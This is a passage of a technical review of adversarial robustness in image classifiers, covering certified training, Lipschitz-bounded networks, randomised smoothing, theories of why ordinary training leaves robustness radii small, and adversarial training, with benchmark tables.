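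|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network classifies 17.85% of test images correctly but without a proof of robustness. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for 17.00% of test images and fails on the other 0.85%. Loose proofs can therefore explain at most a twentieth of this gap between clean and certified accuracy, and at most about a quarter of the gap at 2/255. The share may be lower in both cases, because AutoAttack could have missed some adversarial examples.

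Better verifiers would therefore raise these certified figures only slightly. Most of the loss happens in training. At 8/255, for example, the teacher has a clean accuracy of 73.55% and an accuracy under attack of 41.99%, while the student has 53.69% and 36.69%. The verifier can prove almost all of the student's robustness, but it could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

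The size of the unresolved share depends on the training method. Melis and colleagues compared CC-DIST and AD-CERT at 2/255, using the same teacher and settings. CC-DIST had 69.97% accuracy under attack but only 59.80% certified accuracy, while AD-CERT had 68.38% and 65.20%. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the measure, and a higher certified accuracy doesn't always mean a larger typical radius.

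### Keeping the Lipschitz constant at 1

Certified training still needs a verifier. With a small, known Lipschitz constant, one ordinary evaluation of the network is enough. In the ℓ2 norm, the radius is at least

margin / (√2 · L)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the full list of scores. For AlexNet, the product of the layers' bounds was about 790,000, which made this guarantee useless. Lipschitz-bounded networks give every layer a constant of 1, so the product is also 1 however many layers there are.

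A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. Keeping this value at 1 is enough for a valid certificate, but the certified radius may still be too small to be useful. If a layer preserves length in one direction and shrinks it in all others, most differences between images fade as they pass through the network, and the final margins are tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect any input without changing its length.

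ReLU units cause a similar problem. They have a constant of 1, but they turn the pair (2, −3) into (2, 0), which shortens it from about 3.6 to 2. The MinMax activation outputs the larger value of each pair and then the smaller, so the length stays the same. Taking the absolute value also preserves length.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of this research, describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal:

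- Add a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW departs from the identity matrix. This gives matrices that are only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is not strictly 1.
- Compute W from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or at least one that never stretches its input. For a 2 by 2 rotation, the parameter could be the angle, which gradient descent can change freely.
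- Start with an orthogonal W and multiply it by a small rotation at every training step, so that it never stops being orthogonal.

Most methods compute W from free parameters, which slows training because they must repeat the computation for every layer at every step.

Transformers don't fit this scheme easily. In a standard attention layer, the weights depend on the input, and there is no limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

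### Why the loss has to reward margin

With L fixed at 1, the certified radius depends only on the margin. A margin of 0.01 is enough to classify an image correctly, but it certifies a radius of only 0.007. A loss that stops decreasing once predictions are correct can therefore produce an accurate network with almost no certified robustness.

One remedy is to subtract √2·L·ε from the correct class's score during training, where ε is the desired radius. For ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, the subtracted amount is 0.2. Training then treats an image with a lead of 0.1 as misclassified and keeps increasing the lead until it exceeds 0.2, which is enough to certify the desired radius. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus the same amount. The network certifies an image when the extra class does not have the highest score.

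An ordinary network can have a large margin but a small robustness radius if its L is large. Brau, Piras and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of ℓ2 norm about 0.07 is enough to eliminate it. At the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

Training for larger margins lowers clean accuracy. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data, AOL has a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a certified accuracy of 49.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. The best newer network has 85.0% and 43.3%, respectively. AOL has the higher certified accuracy at this radius because it misclassifies more images but has wider margins on others.

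### LipNeXt

Lipschitz-bounded networks used to perform poorly on ImageNet, and making them larger helped little. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with up to two billion parameters. They update the networks' orthogonal matrices with small rotations, approximate these rotations with a few terms of a power series to save compute, and remove the accumulated error after each pass through the data.

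They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero value, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels one position up, down, left or right, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

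The table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks at ℓ2 radii. The two CIFAR-10 networks used extra images from a generative model, as did BRONet on ImageNet, but LipNeXt on ImageNet did not.

| Network | Parameters | Dataset | ε | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| BRONet | 86 million | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
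| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | ImageNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain at ε = 1 is large. At ε = 36/255 on ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point above that of BRONet with generated images, though LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters.

Hu and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, again at ε = 1. A network with a billion parameters reached 51.7% clean and 30.0% certified accuracy. These figures are higher than those for the full dataset because there are fewer classes to confuse. Their billion-parameter network trained on all classes reached 21.1% certified accuracy.

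These proved radii are much larger than the radii of ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 108/255, so its median certified radius over the whole test set is more than 0.42. Attacks on an ordinary WideResNet showed that its median radius is at most 0.09. On ImageNet, the network trained for ε = 1 certifies that radius for more than half of the images it classifies correctly, so its median radius on those images is above 1, compared with at most 0.09 for an ordinary ResNet-50. However, it classifies only 41% of images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% correctly.

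### How tight and how reliable Lipschitz certificates are

Hu and colleagues report clean and certified accuracies for LipNeXt but no results under attack. On ImageNet at ε = 1, the true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere between the certified accuracy of 22.4% and the clean accuracy of 41.0%. The certified radius is calculated as if the lead falls at the fastest rate the constant allows, all the way to the boundary. If the lead falls half as fast, the true radius is at least twice the certified one.

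The certificate would be exact if the lead always fell at the maximum rate. Brau, Piras and colleagues describe two-class networks designed so that the score's gradient has length 1 everywhere. Near the boundary, the score then equals the distance to it, so the certificate is exact. Ordinary training on a 1-Lipschitz architecture only ensures that the gradient's length is at most 1.

Programming and rounding errors can also make certificates wrong. The power method, a common way to compute the largest singular value, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overestimates the radius. According to the review, Tobler and colleagues found flaws in GloRo's original code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though many of those images had adversarial examples within that distance.

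### Lipschitz networks for the ℓ∞ norm

Networks designed for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certification each do best in their own norm. An ℓ2 certificate of r implies an ℓ∞ certificate of only r/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 implies the same accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.95/255. That is close to IBP's result at 2/255 and about nine points below AD-CERT's. AD-CERT's ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, because an ℓ2 perturbation might be concentrated in a single pixel.

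Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, designed a unit for the ℓ∞ norm. It compares each input with a stored weight, takes the largest absolute difference and adds a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε, so a network built from these units is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Each score can therefore change by at most ε, and the margin between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2ε, which gives a certified radius of half the margin.

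These networks are hard to train because only the input that differs most from its weight affects a unit's output, so the other weights get no gradient. Zhang and colleagues used a smoother approximation of the gradient and reached a certified accuracy of 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet, a later 1-Lipschitz design, reached 40.39%, about 4.5 points more than AD-CERT, but at 2/255 it reached only 56.94%, about eight points less than AD-CERT. The certified accuracy of ReLU networks at 8/255 has stalled near 36%. Their arithmetic does not explain this, and SortNet shows that other networks can exceed it.

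### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing works with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. It defines a new classifier whose prediction at x is the class that the original, or base, classifier most often assigns to x plus Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard certificate for it in 2019. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes a typical procedure for CIFAR-10:

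1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and choose the most common class.
2. Classify 10,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the class's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is at least 0.5, certify an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

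The formula is another Lipschitz bound. If P(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the chosen class, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier is. Suppose σ = 0.5 and P(x) = 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(P(x)) is 2.33. No other class can win until P falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹(P) is zero. The input must move a distance of at least 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, for that to happen.

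In practice, p must allow for sampling error. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the chosen class, the lower limit is about 0.9865 and the certified radius is about 1.11.

### What the certificate covers and what it costs

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Smoothing doesn't alter the base classifier's decision boundary, so the base classifier may still change its prediction after a shift of 0.05, and there is no guarantee if it is used alone to save time.

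Hu and colleagues point out that the vote takes thousands or tens of thousands of evaluations per image, which is so slow that most researchers test on 1,000 images or fewer. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compared smoothing with Lipschitz-bounded networks for labelling every pixel of a street scene. The Lipschitz networks were about 600 times faster for comparable certificates. Each smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, up to 0.1% in the procedure above.

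The sample count limits the largest possible radius. Even if all N copies get the same class, N samples can't show that the probability is 1. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is 0.001 to the power 1/N, which gives these maximum radii:

| Noisy copies | Highest p | Maximum radius, σ = 0.25 | Maximum radius, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
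| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 |

Taking ten times as many samples increases the maximum radius by only about 20% to 30%. The maximum grows in proportion to σ, but a larger σ also makes the images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, roughly 24 times the certified radius in the example. A classifier trained without such noise usually performs badly on it, so researchers originally trained the base classifier on noisy images.

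Later work puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the two together as the base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and reported in 2022 a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at the much smaller radius of 0.14. Smoothing therefore gives much better ℓ2 results on ImageNet, but it takes more computation and has a small chance of error.

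### The dimension limit

Smoothing is much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. For Gaussian noise, the ℓ∞ certificate is the ℓ2 certificate divided by √n, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. The radius of 1.16 in the example becomes about 5.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a standard ImageNet image, it becomes about 0.8/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel.

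Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution. For a wide class of such distributions, they prove that the largest ℓp radius smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as

1 / n^(1/2 − 1/p)

for p greater than 2. In ℓ∞ this is 1/√n, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. They also show that noise spread evenly over an ℓ∞ ball has an even worse limit, of order 1/n.

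*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that methods using only the probability of the correct class cannot certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius that stays above a fixed multiple of 1/√n as the dimension n grows.

Cohen and colleagues had hoped that high-resolution images would tolerate more noise. If each pixel of an image becomes four identical pixels, averaging each group of four halves the noise, so the classifier could tolerate twice the σ. The ℓ2 radius would then double along with √n, and the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. This works only to the extent that the extra pixels are redundant. For a fixed σ, the ℓ∞ certificate always shrinks as the resolution increases.

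*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the concern about dimension to ℓ2, but the upper bound it cites on the certified radius doesn't show that Gaussian ℓ2 certificates shrink with dimension when σ stays fixed. The bound is 5/√n times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√n, so the dimension cancels and the bound is about 5σ.

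These results limit the radius that smoothing can prove, but they don't directly limit the network's robustness radius. A network with a large ℓ∞ radius could still get a tiny ℓ∞ certificate from smoothing.

### How loose smoothing certificates can be

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) must hold for every base classifier with the same p, so it gives the exact radius for the worst case, a single flat boundary. For boundaries of other shapes, the true radius of the smoothed classifier can be much larger.

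Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier assigns class A to everything between two parallel flat boundaries, with x halfway between them. If 99% of noisy copies of x fall between the boundaries, each boundary is about 1.29 from x. The vote changes when x reaches either boundary, so the true radius is about 1.29, and the certified radius of 1.16 is 90% of that.

Now suppose class A fills a ball centred on x in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, again with 99% of noisy copies inside. A shift of x is almost at right angles to nearly all the noise, so it barely changes how far the copies are from the centre. Half of the copies leave the ball only when x has moved by about 6.8. The certificate is still 1.16, about a sixth of the true radius.

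Real class regions are neither slabs nor balls, so these examples can't show how loose the published certificates are. Measuring that would require attacking the smoothed classifier itself, and a successful attack has to change the outcome of a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the input. Better certificates need more information about the base classifier than p. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that information about how the probabilities change near x already gives larger certified radii. Methods that use extra information can be slow, however, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes one as about 100 times slower than methods that use only p.

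## Why ordinary training leaves the radius small

Certified networks have much larger radii than ordinary ones but are less accurate. However, the distances between classes in standard image datasets don't force accurate classifiers to have small radii. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why ordinary training still produces a small radius, but most of the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer.

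### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels are a distance 2r apart, no classifier can get both right and have a radius above r at both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels in four datasets, excluding a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

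| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Half the smallest training distance is 0.37 on MNIST and 0.106, or 27/255, on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks have much smaller radii, with verified means of at most 0.068 for the fully connected MNIST networks and about 1/255 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, on the images where the verifier returned an answer.

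Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate with a radius of at least r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image of class A is at least 2r from every other class. Any change smaller than r leaves it less than r from A and more than r from the other classes, so the prediction stays the same.

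This classifier requires every image that could belong to a class, including images nobody has collected. If it has only the training images, and a new photograph is at distance a from the nearest image of its own class and b from the nearest image of another, the guaranteed radius is (b − a)/2. For photographs compared pixel by pixel, b is often smaller than a. The measurements also can't rule out closer pairs in the full distribution, although Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare if the test sets contain none.

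Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, argue that half the distance to another class can be too generous an estimate. For each image, they find the weighted average of its nearest neighbours in another class that lies closest to the image. On CIFAR-10, most of these averages are blurs with no recognisable object, so a classifier shouldn't have to keep the original label there. The table gives ℓ2 distances.

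| Dataset | Half the smallest distance to another class | Smallest distance to an average |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | 1.20 | 1.65 |

The new estimate is tighter for SVHN and CIFAR-10 but not for the other two datasets. Even 0.58 is about six times 0.09, the upper bound that attacks gave for the median radius of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The 0.58 is also a worst case, since only 132 of the 450,000 averages for CIFAR-10 are closer than 1.38.

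A limited dataset may not be enough to find a robust classifier, even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there are two-class problems on which every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. On these same problems, a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy is easy to learn. The problems are artificial, and it is unclear how closely image datasets resemble them.

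### Implicit bias

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. The tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions and not others is called its implicit bias. Earlier work had characterised this bias for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two classes and a standard loss. Once gradient descent with very small steps fits all the data, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

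minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ is the list of all weights, N is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, either 1 or −1. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve a given margin also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that this no longer holds once the network has a hidden layer.

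One example uses n training images with n pixels each. Image i has the value √n at pixel i and zero elsewhere, and half the images belong to each class. Each image has its own hidden unit, which raises the network's output if the image is in one class and lowers it if the image is in the other. Unit i computes ReLU(2xᵢ/√n − 1), which is 1 on image i and 0 unless pixel i exceeds √n/2. The network's robustness radius is therefore √n/2, or about 28 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

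If unit i instead computes ReLU(xᵢ/√n), the outputs on the training images stay the same but the weights are smaller, so the solution is better by the criterion above. But now any increase in a pixel switches on its unit. For an image with label 1, raising the n/2 pixels of the other class by 4/√n each changes the output from 1 to −1. This change to the image has an ℓ2 length of only 2.8, however large n is.

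Vardi and colleagues prove a general version for m training images of length √n that are nearly at right angles to one another. If the classes are reasonably balanced, a perturbation of length of order √(n/m) along a single direction flips the prediction for every training image, even though a network with a radius proportional to √n exists. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any initial weights, but it requires m to be smaller than n and covers only training images. In their experiments on random points with random labels, the same direction still flipped predictions when m was as large as n^1.5. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

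*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to test images and larger datasets. Its data form k clusters, each with one of two labels, and the cluster centres have length √n and are nearly at right angles to each other. Some network classifies almost all new points correctly with a radius above √n/8. Gradient descent also reaches an accurate network, but its radius is at most of order √(n/k) on nearly all new points.

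The formula for the radius, margin divided by gradient, explains the difference. Near a given point, the robust network responds only to the direction of that point's own cluster, while the trained network responds to all k cluster directions, which makes its gradient about √k times larger for a similar margin. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier is accurate on the same data and has a radius of order √n, so the data don't force the radius to be small.

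### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar clusters, rescaled so that the centres have length 1. They argue that when initial weights are small, ReLU units align with the average direction of a whole class. The resulting classifier has a radius of about 1/√K for K clusters, or about 0.1 for 100 clusters. If the units align with individual clusters instead, the radius can be about 0.71 for any K.

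Multiplying each ReLU output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights favours units that align with individual cluster centres. If a class has six clusters, a unit pointing in their average direction has a cosine of 0.41 with each centre, so multiplying by the squared cosine cuts its output there to a sixth. A unit that points straight at one centre keeps its full output at that centre.

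Min and Vidal proved the radii for these two idealised classifiers but only conjectured that training reaches such classifiers. Their experiment with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture. *Feature Averaging* (2024) later proved, in a related setting, that gradient descent makes each hidden unit's weights a weighted average of the useful features. When the task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, the modified activation improved robustness and slightly improved accuracy. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theory may not explain the improvement.

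### Weights that training leaves alone

Gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights only by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the part of each weight vector outside that subspace keeps its random initial value. This part doesn't affect the network's outputs on the training data, but an attacker can use it to change the output by perturbing an input in directions outside the subspace.

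Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences for standard initial weights, with only the hidden layer trained. If a of the h hidden units are active at an input, and u of the n input directions are unused, then with high probability the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

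√(a·u / (2·h·n))

With half the units active and 90% of directions unused, this is 0.47 for any n. An image's length grows as √n, while the output on the images closest to the boundary grows far more slowly, so the change needed to cross the boundary becomes small relative to the image's length.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, so the researchers also proved that a short change in the unused directions flips the prediction. The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units, so for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, it covers only networks with fewer than ten hidden units. They describe this as a limitation of their proof technique.

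Real images fit the subspace assumption only roughly. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance, and on MNIST, 86 of the 784 do. The remaining directions still contain some variation, so training can slowly change the weights along them.

The theory suggests enlarging the radius by starting from smaller weights or by adding a penalty that shrinks all weights during training. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST images reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace. The decision boundary moved further from the images in directions outside the subspace but barely moved in directions within it. Attacks that could change the images in any direction also needed larger changes.

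Weight penalties are common in ordinary training. With a penalty of 0.0005 and a constant step size of 0.1, 80,000 steps would shrink a weight that receives no gradient from the loss to about 2% of its initial value. Networks trained with such penalties still have small radii, so leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the main cause in these networks.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the small radius comes from patterns in the data that really do predict the label. The paper defines a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature,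 including ones that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

Their main experiment relabels adversarial examples:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Add a small change that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

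The new network classified the real test images accurately. This also worked when all images of the same true class received the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see suggested the wrong answer. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that real cats share.

In another experiment, they rebuilt every training image to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on these images made a network somewhat robust, which they took as evidence that removing fragile features from the data is enough. The effect is weak against stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

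Nakkiran replied to the relabelling experiment by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that fragile features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs and measured how common they are. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. A change that barely affects the average prediction of the four probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network rather than a feature of the data. Bugs are easy to disrupt. After the small crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86% of examples built to fool only one network went back to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

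Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small perturbation sizes, and fragile features dominated at larger ones. The robustness radius depends on the smallest change that fools the network, so a bug may set an ordinary network's radius at many images, even if most attacks at the usual sizes exploit features. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers used attacks of fixed size and didn't search for the nearest boundary. They also expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum.

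### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are fragile because they use too little of the information in their input. Its simplest theorem assumes n random points in n dimensions, each with its own class. The network is effectively linear, and its output for each class is exactly 1 on that class's point and 0 on the others.

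The points are about √(2n) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point has a radius of about √(2n)/2, or about 39 for n = 3,072. The network's output for one class must not respond to the other n − 1 points, which leaves only one direction it can depend on. A random point of length √n extends only about 1 unit in that direction, so a change of length about 2 is typically enough to swap the scores of two classes, whatever n is. The network's radius is therefore about 1/√n of the best possible.

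The theorem holds regardless of how the network is trained, but it requires one example per class and as many classes as pixels, which is far from normal image classification. Gao and colleagues extend it to many more points and to some nonlinear networks, and report that experiments on trained networks, including some trained on ImageNet, match the theory.

### Superposition

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition and links it to adversarial examples. Suppose the output for one feature has a weight of 1 on that feature and, because of overlaps, a weight of 0.1 on each of 900 others. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is then √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, compared with 1 without the overlaps. An attacker who slightly changes all the features at once can therefore get the same effect with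 a change about a third as large.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that in small artificial networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper makes only a cautious claim about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of this vulnerability. In their toy models, altering superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only the second effect, which could also occur if adversarial training removed fragile features for some other reason, leaving fewer to store.

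*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and vision transformers, and concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Arora and colleagues (2026), notes that a formula for an attack that exploits overlaps between features doesn't establish that the overlaps are the source of the vulnerability.

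### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations differ on whether an adversarial example for one network should fool another. In the proofs by Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues, the damaging direction depends only on the data, so it should work on every network trained on that data. In the proof by Melamed and colleagues, the damaging direction comes from the random initial weights, so it should not transfer to a network that started from different ones.

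The 2013 MNIST results fall in between. The smallest changes that fooled one network rarely fooled networks trained on other images, but enlarged versions did so far more often. Crawford and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where small changes often relied on quirks of one network and larger ones relied on weaknesses the networks shared.

Implicit bias and fragile features are compatible explanations. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, summing the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label of ±1, gives a linear feature that predicts the label almost perfectly. An input change of order √(n/k) can reverse that prediction, so the feature is useful but fragile. They also prove that training produces a network sensitive to this feature even though a more robust network exists, which the data alone can't explain.

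Feature compression is harder to reconcile with implicit bias. If the points in the theorem by Gao and colleagues were exactly at right angles to each other, their linear network would have the best possible radius, √(2n)/2, because each class's output could use the whole of its point. Vardi and colleagues found a small radius for such points when the network had to group them into two classes. The two results therefore describe different failures. Feature compression makes the output depend on too small a part of the input, while implicit bias makes it respond to too many directions at once.

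Gao and colleagues also dispute that fragile features are fragile in themselves. They argue that such a feature may be part of a robust one, so removing it from the data would discard information that a robust classifier needs. They note that networks trained on images rebuilt from "robust" features are still fragile, and take this as evidence that the data are not the only cause. But Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt images still contain fragile features, so low robust accuracy after training on them can't show whether the data or the network causes the fragility.

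## How far adversarial training enlarges the radius

Adversarial training enlarges the radius by training a network on altered images that currently fool it. On CIFAR-10, it can make the typical ℓ2 radius about eight times larger. However, many radii end up close to the training ε, some stay near zero, and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss within a distance ε of it:

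minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the list of weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. If the inner maximum is small enough at an image, no change up to size ε can fool the network there. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, each training step worked like this:

1. Move each image to a random point within ε.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 per pixel.
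3. Update the weights to reduce the loss at the resulting images.

The third step treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. ReLU networks don't meet its conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were very similar, which suggests that gradient attacks rarely miss a much worse point.

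The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly.

Adversarial training takes less compute when it uses a single step of the fast gradient sign method. At large ε, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way overfit to the single-step examples and gained no resistance to PGD. Starting the step from a random point seems to help. Bosman and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a random start at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD was 41.1%, compared with 42.2% after full PGD training and zero after ordinary training.

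### Radii before and after

Paiton and colleagues measured boundary distances for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one of them adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5. They used 100 test images that both networks classified correctly. For each distance, the table gives the number of images whose nearest boundary, of those they found, was farther away.

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
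|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

Interpolating between the rows gives median radii of about 0.11 and 0.84. Both are upper bounds because they come from a search. Verification confirms the gain on smaller networks. Bosman and colleagues found that PGD training raised the mean proved radius of one traffic-sign network from 0.008 to 0.027 in ℓ∞, while test accuracy fell from 80% to 61%.

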